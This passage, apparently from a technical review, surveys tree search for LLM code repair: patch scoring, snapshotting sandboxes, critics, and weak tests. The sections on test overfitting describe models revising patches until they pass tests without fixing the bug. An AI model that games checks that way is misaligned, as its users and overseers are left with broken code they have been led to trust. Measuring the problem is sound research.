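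A patch's score depends on how many tests the bug has. If there are more than ten, the score is the share that the patch passes. Many bugs in Defects4J, a collection of 835 bugs from Java projects, have only one test that exposes the fault, so nearly every failed patch would get the same score. For these, the model rates the patch five times and the search averages the ratings. A patch that doesn't compile gets −1, and one identical to its parent gets half its rating.

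APRMCTS also changes the backup step. A patch's new value is

Q′ = 0.8 × (average value of its revisions, weighted by visits) + 0.2 × Q

where Q is its previous value. Suppose a patch has a value of 0.6 and its first revision scores 0.2. Its value drops to 0.28, and the search will probably try another branch. If the revision had scored 0.9, the value would have risen to 0.84. The quality of a patch's revisions thus soon outweighs its own rating, which makes sense if the aim is to find patches worth revising further. It also means that one poor revision can hide a promising patch.

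Hu and colleagues compared the search with two ways of writing patches without a tree, all limited to 16 patches per bug. The second column of numbers comes from asking the model to reason step by step before it writes each patch. These are the numbers of Defects4J bugs that each method fixed correctly:

| Model | Patches only | With reasoning | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 128 | 131 | 158 |
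| GPT-3.5 | 132 | 139 | 159 |
| Yi-Coder-9B | 106 | 137 | 143 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 87 | 93 | 95 |
| Stable-Code-3B | 58 | 60 | 62 |

The second comparison is more informative because both methods use step-by-step reasoning. Tree search fixed 27 more bugs with GPT-4o-mini and 20 more with GPT-3.5, but only two to six more with the smaller models. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger models' more accurate ratings, which fits CodeTree's poor results when a small model was its critic.

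This is better evidence for tree search than SWE-Search provides, because every method generated the same number of patches. But the methods used different amounts of computation. The search can make five rating calls for each failed patch, and the model also reviews its own patches, which may improve them even without tree search.

The paper's main result is that GPT-3.5 with tree search fixed 201 bugs, 69 more than the model fixed alone. However, the search used 32 patches per bug, while the model alone had 16. With 16 patches each, the search fixed 27 more bugs than the model alone. Doubling the search's budget from 16 to 32 patches fixed 42 more bugs, but a later experiment with 500 patches added only another 11.

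These counts also use a looser standard than a resolve rate. The search can run all the tests and keeps every patch that passes them, and a person then checks whether any is correct. With 32 patches, the search found passing patches for 280 bugs, but none of the passing patches was correct for 79 of them. An automatic system would have had to submit a wrong patch for each of those 79 bugs, with no way to detect the error.

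On ConDefects, a set of bugs from programming contests, tree search fixed more bugs when it was allowed more patches. It fixed 204 of the Python bugs with 48 patches and 264 with 96. ChatRepair, which revises patches one after another without a tree, fixed 241 with a limit of 500. *APRMCTS* says the 48-patch search beat ChatRepair by 39 bugs, but its own figures show that this lead is over GPT-3.5 used on its own.

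In a 2026 revision, Hu and colleagues renamed the system PSearch and tested it on SWE-bench Lite with Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model. PSearch resolved 164 of the 300 issues, compared with 129 for ChatRepair and 113 for the model without either method. The lead over ChatRepair suggests that a tree of revisions can work better than a single sequence. But PSearch received the exact location of each fault and ran the benchmark's hidden tests during the search, so its 54.7% resolve rate isn't comparable with those of agents that have to find the fault and can't see those tests.

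The revision also reports that, on Defects4J, the search with 32 patches took 50 minutes and cost $0.06 per bug. RepairAgent, an agent without a search tree, took about 15 minutes and cost $0.14. Tree search was cheaper because it used far fewer tokens, but a developer would have waited more than three times as long for the fix.

### Reusing trajectories in 2026

A system like SWE-Search is harder to use with newer agents. Its value function has a separate prompt for each kind of action, which works when the agent has a fixed set of tools, but many current agents write their own shell commands. Ding and Zhang (2026) argue in *SWE-Replay* that nobody can prepare a prompt for every command an agent might write, so they didn't compare their method directly with SWE-Search.

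SWE-Replay still returns to earlier steps but drops the value function and backup. The first attempt starts from scratch. Each later attempt has a 50% chance of doing the same; otherwise, it branches from a step in a saved trajectory. Before branching, the system discards trajectories whose patches broke existing tests.

To choose a step, SWE-Replay groups steps by which files the agent had already looked at, and favours groups with few steps. A group of *v* steps has weight e^(1/v), so a group with one step is about 2.5 times as likely to be chosen as a group with ten. Within the group, it favours steps where the agent wrote more paragraphs of reasoning, on the theory that these were difficult decisions. A step with five paragraphs is about 7.4 times as likely to be chosen as one with three. The agent then replaces the chosen step and continues from there.

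Ding and Zhang compared this with independent sampling at ten attempts per issue on SWE-bench Verified, using the same method to pick the final patch in both cases. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and the simple agent mini-SWE-agent, the resolve rate rose from 58.0% to 60.2%, while the cost per issue fell from $1.52 to $1.32 because the early steps were not repeated. With Gemini 3 Pro, the resolve rate rose from 75.4% to 75.6%, a difference of one issue, and the cost fell from $2.88 to $2.38. The largest improvement was with the open-weight model Devstral Small 2, which went from 31.0% to 38.0% on a multilingual version of the benchmark. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, the same model gained only a quarter of a percentage point.

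They also tested whether a language model could choose better steps to branch from. On 50 issues, branching from steps the model rated highly resolved 54%, branching from random steps resolved 56%, and the full method resolved 60%. Each issue accounts for two percentage points, so the order could easily change in another run. Using the ratings raised the total cost from $1.53 with random steps to $3.31, which is hard to justify without a clear improvement.

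Other work from 2026 also uses less of the MCTS algorithm. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) has a model compare possible next actions during a run and drop the weak ones before the agent carries them out. This avoids generating several complete trajectories, and avoids the delays that the paper associates with tree search. *PhoenixRepair* (2026), in its survey of earlier agents, gives SWE-Search and LingmaAgent, both from 2024, as its examples of MCTS.

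Researchers have also moved some of the search from solving issues to training models. *MCTS Refined CoT* uses MCTS to produce and check step-by-step reasoning about issues, then trains a model on that reasoning so that the model doesn't need tree search when it is used. *SWE-Trail* (2026) collects training trajectories by using earlier attempts at an issue to guide new ones. It compares alternatives at most once per run and does not back up values. *SWE-Exp*, by Chen, Lin and colleagues, addresses the related problem that agents, including those with tree search, normally start each issue with no memory of previous ones, so they can repeat an approach that already failed on a similar bug.

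## What if the environment cannot be rewound?

*SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall et al., 2025) returns to an earlier state by restoring a git commit, but an agent with a command line can change much more than the files that git tracks.

Suppose an agent is fixing a web application. It upgrades a package, adds a column to the test database, starts the server and then makes a bad edit. If the search uses git to return to the first step, the source files are restored, but the new package is still installed, the database still has the extra column and the server is still running the bad edit from memory. The next branch may then fail a test because of something the abandoned branch did, and backup will lower the value of the wrong node.

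Restoring only some of this state can make matters worse. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) gives the example of a Python process connected to a database. If a new branch copies only the database, the process keeps outdated information about the database's structure in memory. If the branch copies only the process, both branches write to the same database. The agent's conversation must also match the restored state, or the model will rely on changes that no longer exist.

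### Four ways to go back

The table compares the usual methods and lists a snapshot of a whole virtual machine as a variant of the container snapshot. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives typical ranges for git and Docker, and reports the other times from measurements on SWE-Search trees for issues from SWE-bench Verified.

| Method | What it restores | What it misses | Time to save | Time to restore |
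|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git, with a working copy per branch | Tracked files | Packages, most databases, processes | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s |
| Replaying the actions | Whatever the commands reproduce | Anything random or dependent on time | 0.3 s | 14.2 s |
| Container snapshot (Docker) | All files in the container | Running processes | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s |
| Virtual machine snapshot (E2B) | Files and processes | Outside services | 1.1 s | 0.4 s |
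| Process checkpoint plus copied files | Files and the agent's process | Outside services | 0.6 s | 0.6 s |

Replay needs almost no storage, but each replay takes 14.2 seconds. Rerunning the old commands takes about half of that time, and restarting the agent and reloading its index of the code takes most of the rest. A search of 30 iterations returned to an earlier state about 28 times on average, so replay would add more than six minutes per search.

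Ding and Zhang's SWE-Replay checks the agent's past commands for changes outside the repository, such as package installations. If it finds none, it uses git to apply a saved list of file changes, which takes seconds. Otherwise it replays the commands.

Another solution is to limit what the agent may do. *TenonAgent* (2026) restores a sandbox from its saved files alone, as long as every action runs as a new process and leaves no server, open connection or live interpreter behind. If a task needs a background server, the system keeps the sandbox running instead.

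### Searching without going back

*Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev et al., 2025) calls an environment non-serializable if a program can't save its state at an arbitrary step and restore it later, and puts Docker containers in this class. CRIU, the standard Linux tool for process checkpoints, can't guarantee that shared memory and connections between processes survive, and background processes may come back with different IDs. Rerunning the earlier commands is slow and may end in a different state, because commands can depend on the clock, on outside systems or on the order in which processes run.

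They therefore replaced tree search with two methods that never return to an earlier state. The first is one-step lookahead. At each step, the model proposes K actions, and a second model, the critic, scores each one based on the agent's history so far. The agent carries out only the highest-scoring action. In the Django issue from the previous section, the model might propose both editing the default method and reading the code that attaches it. If the critic scores reading higher, the agent reads the code instead of making the wrong edit.

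The second method, trajectory selection, runs the agent N times independently, each time from the start in a fresh container. The trained critic scores the last action of each run, and the system submits the patch from the highest-scoring run.

### Training the critic

The critic estimates Q(s, a), the expected final reward if the agent takes action *a* after history *s* and then carries on as usual. The reward is 1 if the finished patch solves the issue and 0 if it doesn't.

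Zainullina and colleagues collected 6,500 issues from 2,500 Python repositories for training, leaving out the SWE-bench test issues. An agent based on Qwen2.5-72B attempted all of them, and the results supplied the rewards. The researchers fine-tuned the agent on a selection of its successful runs, had it try again and repeated the process. This produced a better agent and 80,000 trajectories, including failures. They trained the critic on these trajectories, starting from Llama 3.1 70B and replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number at the end of each turn.

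The rewards cover only complete runs, so each earlier step needs a target of its own. Zainullina and colleagues used TD(λ), a standard method from reinforcement learning, which works backwards from the end of the run:

y(t) = γ · [(1 − λ) · Q(t+1) + λ · y(t+1)]

y(t) is the target for step *t*, Q(t+1) is the critic's current estimate for the next step, and the last step's target is the reward itself. If λ and γ are both 1, every step of a failed run gets a target of 0, even a sensible search that found the right file. If λ is 0, each target depends on the critic's estimate for the next step, which is unreliable early in training. A λ of 0.7 worked best. With this setting, if the critic's next estimate is 0.6 and the next target is 0.1, the search step gets a target of 0.25.

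The factor γ makes distant rewards count for less. Success rates rose as γ approached 1. At lower values, the agent took fewer steps and tended to skip useful ones that bring no immediate reward, such as reproducing the bug or testing the fix.

### What the two methods gained

The main comparisons use 50 randomly chosen issues from SWE-bench Verified, with K = 4. The agent sometimes runs out of context before submitting a patch, so the researchers normally restarted such runs, up to ten times. The table gives resolve rates in percent.

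| Method | Qwen, no restarts | Qwen | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 16.2 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| One run with lookahead | 26.8 | 32.4 | 29.2 |
| Best of 5 runs | 27.2 | 32.3 | 34.0 |
| Best of 5 runs with lookahead | 36.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Best of 10 runs | 31.3 | 37.6 | not reported |
| Best of 10 runs with lookahead | 41.7 | 44.1 | not reported |

With Qwen, one run with lookahead did as well as choosing among five ordinary runs. It should also use less compute, since most of the compute in a long run goes to reading the history, and lookahead multiplies only the text that the agent writes. But this doesn't count the critic, which is a 70-billion-parameter model. Increasing K beyond 8 did not improve results further.

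The methods worked well together, although lookahead helped less as the number of runs grew. On all 500 issues, with K = 8 and N = 15, the Qwen agent resolved 40.8%, then the best result for a system built on open-weight models. Zainullina and colleagues describe this as double the agent's average success rate. Their single-run scores come from the sample of 50 issues, and 40.8% is 1.8 times the score with restarts and 2.5 times the score without them. All three ratios compare one run with 15, each with eight proposals per step.

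The transfer to GPT-4o is more surprising, because the critic wasn't trained on any GPT-4o trajectories. The two methods together raised the resolve rate from 22% to 40%, or nine more issues out of 50, though the 40% comes from a single set of runs. For 48% of issues, at least one of the five runs with lookahead succeeded, and the critic picked a correct patch for about five out of six of those issues. The critic was less useful during a run. Its scores for GPT-4o's successful runs without lookahead stayed flat through the middle, which suggests that it couldn't detect progress there.

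### What the substitutes lose

In lookahead, a critic scores each action before the agent carries it out, so it has to predict the action's consequences. A tree search can try several actions and compare the results. If the tests fail unexpectedly, MCTS can lower the value of the earlier choice and try a different one. An agent using lookahead has to repair the damage through later actions, and the failed attempt stays in its history.

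Trajectory selection can discard a bad run, but no run can build on another's progress. If one run finds the faulty file and then writes a poor patch, the next has to find the file again. MCTS could return to the point where the first run found the file and try several patches from there.

Neither method puts more effort into harder steps or issues. The model proposes K actions even when the next step is obvious, and an easy issue gets as many runs as a hard one. In return, all N runs can happen in parallel. Zainullina and colleagues didn't run MCTS for comparison, so their results don't show how much is lost by treating easy and hard cases alike. They acknowledge that SWE-Search made gains while restoring only files, but expect that approach to struggle with tasks that involve outside systems or depend on timing.

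### Faster copies of a sandbox

By 2026, several groups had made saving a complete sandbox much more efficient. DeltaBox relies on consecutive states being very similar. In SWE-Search trees, one step changed an average of 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of its files.

To save a state, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of files, adds an empty layer for later changes and keeps a paused copy of the agent's process. The copy shares its memory with the original until one of them changes something. To restore that state, DeltaBox switches the file layers and starts a new process from the paused copy. Saving takes about 11 milliseconds, all while the agent waits for the language model, and restoring takes 1.9 milliseconds. DeltaBox doesn't cover everything in the sandbox, because branches still share files outside the task's repository.

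Dong and colleagues replayed 12 recorded searches to measure the effect on total time. Saving and restoring took 41.5% of the running time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox, another platform that copies virtual machines. DeltaBox added only 1% to 2% to the time for model calls and actions.

The benefit of fast snapshots can be much smaller. In *Planarian*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a tree search modelled on SWE-Search on nine system-administration tasks. Saving a full snapshot took ten times as long as saving only the changes, but the whole search took only 9% longer because most of the snapshot work happened during model calls. Fast snapshots therefore matter most when the model responds quickly or the agent has to wait for each save.

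They also matter for programs that are slow to start. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copies a whole running container, including its processes and network connections, without administrator rights. For a chip-design program, this cut copying time from 86.5 seconds to 1.03 seconds. Six copies used 12.2 GB of memory after each had made its own changes, compared with 27.9 GB for six separate restored sessions. The copying times don't include the language model, and the length of the agent's full run still depended mainly on the chip-design program's own slow calculations.

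None of this undoes a change to an outside service. Planarian handles some of these changes by recording how to reverse them. When an agent updates a remote database, a proxy first saves the affected rows. To go back, Planarian reverses the updates, starting with the latest, and then restores the sandbox. On 50 database tasks, this added 3% to the running time.

The approach works only if nobody else is changing the same data, and the proxy rejects any request it can't reverse. Two branches also can't use the database at once, because undoing one branch's changes could corrupt the other's. Parallel branches need a database with built-in branching. *BranchBench* (2026) notes that making a full copy for each branch quickly takes too many resources.

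### Whether the earlier state is worth returning to

Even when an environment can be copied exactly, continuing from the copy may work less well than starting over. Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, compared the two approaches on five command-line tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and a limit of one million tokens per trial. One method made three independent attempts. The other made one attempt, then restored full sandbox snapshots of promising states from it for up to two more. Independent attempts solved 17 of 25 trials, and restoring snapshots solved six. Graviet works for Daytona, the company that makes the snapshots, so the result went against his employer's interest.

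The first attempt used part of the budget, which left some branches too little to finish. The system chose states by simple signs of activity, such as file edits, and some of those states contained plausible but wrong code that the next agent built on. Each new agent also started without the previous agent's conversation and had to work out what had already happened. In one case, a branch used about 190,000 tokens, while a successful fresh attempt needed about 90,000.

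Snapshots did much better on a task that Graviet and Shah designed to store progress in a database outside git. From the same saved point, with 200,000 tokens left, agents with the full snapshot solved four of five trials. Agents that received only the code changes and agents that started over solved none. In the one failure with a snapshot, the agent had the database but declared the task finished without applying the last change.

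*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had much more success with branching. Its system bans background processes, so it can save just the disk after each turn, and it restores the agent's conversation together with the disk. If an attempt fails, the same model reads the test feedback, chooses a step to return to and writes a different action for that step. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks, this raised GPT 5.6 Luna's resolve rate from 42.5% for a single attempt to 85.8%. With all four models tested, the system solved more tasks than four independent attempts while using 32% to 52% as many tokens.

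But SPROUT's feedback comes from the same tests that grade the task, and the search stops as soon as a branch passes them. The independent attempts had no such feedback, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from returning to an earlier state.

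## What happens when the guiding score is wrong?

Grading tests like those that guided SPROUT exist only in benchmarks, so a search elsewhere relies on some other score, which is sometimes wrong. The same score usually decides both which branch to extend and which program to submit, so an error can harm both choices.

### Where the score comes from

Wei and colleagues distinguish process rewards, which score unfinished work, from outcome rewards, which score only a finished answer. Systems for code use five main sources:

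| Source | Typical error | Can it score unfinished work? |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests | Wrong programs pass because the tests miss a case | Only after the model completes the program |
| Model-written tests | The same, plus wrong expected outputs | Only after the model completes the program |
| A model's opinion | Plausible but wrong work gets a high score | Yes, but often badly |
| A trained critic | Style and unfamiliar kinds of work distort the score | Yes, if its training covered single steps |
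| A proof checker | The specification leaves out part of what the user wanted | Sometimes, by rejecting a faulty beginning |

Wei and colleagues describe test execution as a reliable reward for code, but a handful of tests covers few inputs. If a model also writes the tests, it may misread the problem and make the same mistake in both the program and a test, so the incorrect program passes that test.

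Using several models as judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third had been accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of a single one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, the same change raised the share of correct submissions by 3.3 percentage points with 16 candidates.

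A proof checker is the only source in the table that never accepts a false proof. It may reject a correct proof or time out on it, but the search can then try again. The remaining risk is a specification that is too easy to satisfy, so the grading of VerMCTS included a statement hidden from the model.

### The arithmetic of weak tests

Suppose 10% of a model's programs for a problem are correct. All the correct ones pass the public tests, but so do 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 programs, 100 correct ones and 45 wrong ones pass, so 69% of the passing programs are correct. On a harder problem, where only 1% of programs are correct, 10 correct ones pass along with about 50 wrong ones, and the share falls to 17%.

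Drawing more samples doesn't change these shares, because each new program that passes is as likely to be wrong as the last one. Iyengar gives an exact formula for drawing N programs independently and submitting a random one of those that pass:

P(correct submission) = (a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here *a* is the chance that a program is correct and passes, and *s* is the chance that it passes at all. The first factor is the share of passing programs that are correct, which doesn't depend on N. The second is the chance that at least one program passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. The product therefore can't exceed the first factor, however large N is.

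| Programs drawn | Correct one exists (10% problem) | Correct one submitted (10% problem) | Correct one exists (1% problem) | Correct one submitted (1% problem) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 55% | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 69% | 63% | 17% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 69% | over 99.9% | 17% |

On the harder problem, generating 1,000 programs instead of 100 makes it nearly certain that at least one is correct, but doesn't improve the chance of submitting a correct one. With better tests that only 0.5% of wrong programs passed, the ceiling on that chance would rise from 17% to 67%.

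Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests to select programs and much larger test suites to grade them. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For some of these models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so they could not match GPT-4o with any number of samples.

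Across 17 models on HumanEval, Iyengar found that a stronger model's wrong programs are more likely to pass the original tests, with rates from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is probably because strong models make subtler mistakes. They also make fewer mistakes, so their passing programs can still be more likely to be correct. If a model is correct 85% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 95% of its passing programs are correct. If a model is correct 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, the figure is 88%. Because the rate at which wrong programs pass varies so much between models, anyone who switches to a stronger model should measure it again.

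Stroebl and colleagues also accounted for the harm done by submitting a wrong program. They valued a correct submission at 1, no submission at 0, and a wrong submission at a negative number. When that number was −4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they tested, even with no penalty for computation. Easy problems get a passing program within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. With these values, submitting is worthwhile only if the program has more than an 80% chance of being correct, which is higher than both the 69% and the 17% in the example.

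### How optimising the score makes it less reliable

The formula assumes that wrong programs pass at a fixed rate. A tree search can raise that rate, because it returns to programs that almost pass and revises them until they do. Some revisions correct the underlying mistake, while others change only the behaviour that the tests check. Once a pseudo-correct program gets a perfect score, maximum backup gives its whole branch the same score, and many systems stop searching.

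*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra et al., 2025) measured this effect in a revision loop without tree search. Each of 449 issues started with one patch and one model-written test. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed their test, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the benchmark's own tests. The model then had up to 15 rounds to revise the remaining patches or their tests. This produced 22 more passes, of which 14 failed the benchmark's tests, raising the overall failure rate among passing patches to 25.5%. With GPT-4o, the rate rose from 33.0% to 35.9%.

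One of these issues concerned Django's admin pages, which displayed stored JSON data with Python's quotation marks. The model-written test checked one ordinary value. The revised patch converted that value correctly but showed a blank placeholder for any value that JSON can't represent, where the hidden test required the original value.

The 14 failures out of 22 overstate the harm, because patches that fail at first tend to belong to harder issues. The loop also resolved five more issues, after subtracting patches that were already correct or that revision broke. Revision can therefore improve the final result while making a passing test weaker evidence that a patch is correct. Even when the model could not see the test and was told only whether its patch passed, eight of the 14 patches that newly passed still failed the benchmark's tests.

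The problem is older than language models. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes Long and Rinard's study of two earlier repair systems, in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Giving the systems more kinds of edits to try led to fewer correct repairs when they accepted an early passing patch.

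### A second tree that writes tests

AdverMCTS, released in April 2026, tries to improve the tests while the search is running. Li and colleagues first estimated how much weak tests lowered the solve rate. With at most five public tests per problem, an MCTS over thoughts using Qwen3-4B solved 43.44% of 300 APPS problems, compared with 55.33% when the same search could use all the hidden tests. On 300 TACO problems, the score rose from 31.00% to 43.67%. They conclude that the search was already producing correct programs but failing to identify them. Part of the gain could also come from the extra tests guiding the search towards better branches.

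The solver searches for programs and the attacker for tests, each with its own tree:

1. The solver adds a thought to its tree and writes a complete program from it.
2. The program enters a shared pool if it passes the public tests and every test the attacker has added so far.
3. Once the pool holds at least two programs, the attacker looks for an input on which they give different outputs. It gets two rollouts for each of the solver's.
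4. The same language model acts as an arbiter. It reads the problem and the conflicting outputs, then decides which output is correct or discards the input as invalid.
5. A valid input and its correct output become a new test, and the solver's branches that produced failing programs lose 0.1 from their value.

At the end, AdverMCTS submits the program with the best results on the public tests and uses the attacker's tests to break ties.

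Suppose the task is again to find the second-largest distinct value in a list, and no public test has a list with only one distinct value. A program that returns None for such a list and another that crashes would both enter the pool. The attacker might try the list [4, 4], which produces different results in the two programs, and the arbiter could use the problem description to identify None as correct. If every program in the pool crashed in the same way, comparing their results would not reveal the bug.

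The table gives pass@1 at 16 rollouts, or at 16 programs for independent sampling. Each figure averages results over three difficulty levels with 100 problems each.

| Method | APPS, Qwen3-4B | TACO, Qwen3-4B | APPS, Qwen3-8B | TACO, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 36.33 | 24.33 | 20.67 | 12.67 |
| LATS | 38.67 | 30.00 | 26.00 | 20.00 |
| PG-TD | 42.00 | 35.00 | 24.33 | 23.33 |
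| MCTS over thoughts | 43.44 | 31.00 | 31.33 | 21.67 |
| RethinkMCTS | 43.67 | 33.67 | 31.67 | 25.33 |
| AdverMCTS | 49.67 | 38.00 | 36.00 | 28.00 |

AdverMCTS scored highest with both models on both benchmarks, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. With Qwen3-4B, it solved about 19 more APPS problems than MCTS over thoughts and nine more TACO problems than PG-TD. On 300 problems, a score near 45% has a standard error of about 2.9 points. Sixteen rollouts also take more computation in AdverMCTS than in the other methods because it runs an attacker and an arbiter. Li and colleagues therefore counted tokens, and report that AdverMCTS with 16 rollouts was more accurate than the baseline with 32 while using fewer tokens.

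The attacker wasn't tried on independent samples, so the results don't show whether its tests are useful only with a tree of programs. One comparison suggests that much of the benefit comes from using the tests to choose the final program. Using them to lower the values of programs gave an average of 46.0% on APPS, while using them to rank the finished programs gave 49.7%.

The attacker's tests rejected 165 of 291 pseudo-correct programs, a recall of 56.7%. Their precision was 78.95%, so about one in five rejected programs was correct. Together with the reported false-positive rate of 16.1%, these figures imply that the sample also contained about 273 correct programs, of which the tests rejected 44. Filtering therefore raised the share of correct programs from 48% to 65%, but it also discarded about one in six correct programs.

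The arbiter's accuracy was essential. On TACO, 79.88% of the tests it labelled were valid, compared with 37.88% when the programs in the pool voted on the correct output instead. With voting, the APPS score was 43.67%, almost the same as without an attacker.

Giving the attacker two rollouts instead of one raised the score on the hardest APPS problems from 31% to 36%, but three or four brought no further gain and sometimes made results worse. Li and colleagues suggest that a longer search for disagreement finds barely valid inputs, which give the solver unreliable tests. The attacker's score, which measures disagreement between programs, therefore has the same weakness as the tests it was meant to improve.

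### How accurate a judge must be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, controlled the accuracy of the score. CodeLlama-13B wrote database queries and short Python programs for arithmetic problems. In re-ranking, the simplest method, the model sampled programs independently and a judge chose which one to submit. Tree search repeatedly took the highest-scoring partial program, proposed its next line or query clause, and had the model complete the program so the judge could score it.

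The first experiment gave the judge the right answer, then inverted a set share of its scores at random. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the judge was accurate 80% of the time or less, but better at 90%. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower. Re-ranking scores each finished program once, while tree search needs scores at every step, and one overrated step can lead the later steps in the wrong direction.

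Real judges were usually less accurate than that. Given one correct and one wrong database query, GPT-4-Turbo scored the correct one higher about 76% of the time. On the arithmetic programs it reached 93.8%. Running the code and showing the judge the result helped a great deal, raising GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 67.0% to 90.0% on Spider, the easier of two sets of database questions. The table shows the share of database questions answered correctly with judges that could see execution results:

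| Judge | Spider, re-ranking | Spider, tree search | Bird, re-ranking | Bird, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 65.5 | 62.5 | 21.0 | 22.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0 | 66.0 | 22.3 | 22.7 |
| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned as a judge | 70.3 | 67.5 | 23.7 | 21.7 |

Tree search never had a statistically significant lead with a real judge. When the judge was the fine-tuned one, a question from Bird took 266 seconds with tree search and 16 seconds with re-ranking. Chen and colleagues examined 28 Spider questions that re-ranking answered correctly and tree search did not. In 17 of them, the judge had scored a wrong program above a correct one. After a wrong beginning received a high score, the search rarely tried anything else.

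The 90% figure isn't a general threshold. This search had no exploration bonus and stopped at the first complete program to enter its list, whereas UCT would eventually return to neglected branches. On the other hand, the simulated judge's errors were random, so a second completion from the same line had another chance to be scored correctly. A real judge may overrate the same mistake every time, and more visits won't correct that error.

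### Critics and tests for patches

On repository tasks, tests and critics fail in different ways. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) used a 32-billion-parameter agent to generate 26 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved 64.4% of the issues in at least one attempt. They then compared two ways of choosing a patch. The first kept only the patches that did best on the project's existing tests, then chose among them using tests written by a second agent. The second used a critic trained to predict success from the patch and the agent's whole trajectory.

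Model-written tests and the critic each levelled off at a resolve rate of 42% to 43% when used alone, but combining them raised it to 51.0%. The tests often gave correct and incorrect patches the same result. The critic separated them better, but the agent's stated reasoning influenced its scores, so a confident explanation could raise the score of a bad patch. A correct patch existed for 64.4% of issues, about 13 points more than the combination resolved.

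Later work has improved critics in other ways. *SWE-RM* (2025) argues that, as well as ranking patches well, a critic should classify them accurately and be well calibrated, meaning that patches scored 0.8 succeed about 80% of the time. Calibration matters for any search that compares scores from different situations. *LatentSift* (2026) replaces the first-stage critic in a combined system like Jain's with one that takes less compute. With 16 candidates from the R2E-Gym agent, this cut the tokens used for checking by 49.1% and raised the resolve rate by 1.17 points.

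An imperfect critic can also do harm by rejecting good patches. Iyengar found that when the R2E-Gym agent made only one attempt per issue, discarding patches that scored below 0.5 lowered the resolve rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because there was no other patch to submit. With more attempts, a stricter threshold became worthwhile. Critics may also need retraining when the patches come from a new source. Wu and colleagues describe a re-evaluation of nine patch checkers in which the learned classifiers became less accurate on 1,988 patches from a different repair tool.

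Tests written by models can detect a bug yet fail to distinguish correct fixes from incorrect ones. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues review, filtering patches with such tests produced a set in which 47.8% were correct, but it discarded 80% of the correct patches. In another, the best system wrote tests that failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix for 59.29% of issues. Its tests did this and also classified every sampled patch correctly for only 9.21% of issues. Classifying every patch correctly gets harder as the number of patches grows, which partly explains the low figure.

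### Weak tests in the benchmark itself

The hidden tests that decide a resolve rate also miss some wrong patches. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) used a language model to write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified. Some covered code near the fix that no existing test had run. Others were meant to catch patches that the model had deliberately made wrong but that still passed the existing tests. The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and 2,184 of these (19.78%) failed the new ones. The top agent's resolve rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

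One Django issue required converting a database password to text before passing it to another program. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had logic errors and 35 fixed only part of the problem. Resolve rates also fell by an average of 16.5 points on a subset of SWE-bench Pro, so harder issues don't necessarily come with better tests.

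Stricter tests may instead reject a correct patch because it differs from the developers' version. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 issues, found 53 whose new tests required details of the official fix, and corrected those tests. Even with those issues excluded, 1,683 patches are rejected, or 15.2%. An earlier project, UTBoost, added tests that rejected only 105 of the same patches, so the estimate depends heavily on how researchers write the extra tests.

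People can't always tell whether a patch is correct either. Wu and colleagues describe an audit in which reviewers examined 77 patches that had passed the benchmark but behaved differently from the official fix. The reviewers judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

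## Does tree search beat independent sampling at equal cost?

Better tests and critics make a search's scores more reliable, but computing those scores takes money and time that could go into more attempts. Whether tree search beats independent sampling therefore depends on how researchers measure the resources each method uses. The PG-TD comparison measured them by the number of programs generated, and PG-TD's lead over sampling tended to shrink as that number grew. SWE-Search compared a search of up to 100 iterations with a single run, so the resources were hardly matched.

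### Rollouts, calls, tokens, dollars and seconds

Researchers usually state a budget in rollouts, model calls, tokens, dollars or elapsed time, and each unit leaves something out. A rollout may reuse a stored program or involve several model calls, and a call may produce ten tokens or ten thousand. Token counts combine cheap input tokens with expensive output tokens. Dollar costs depend on a provider's current prices, and elapsed time depends on how much of the work runs in parallel.

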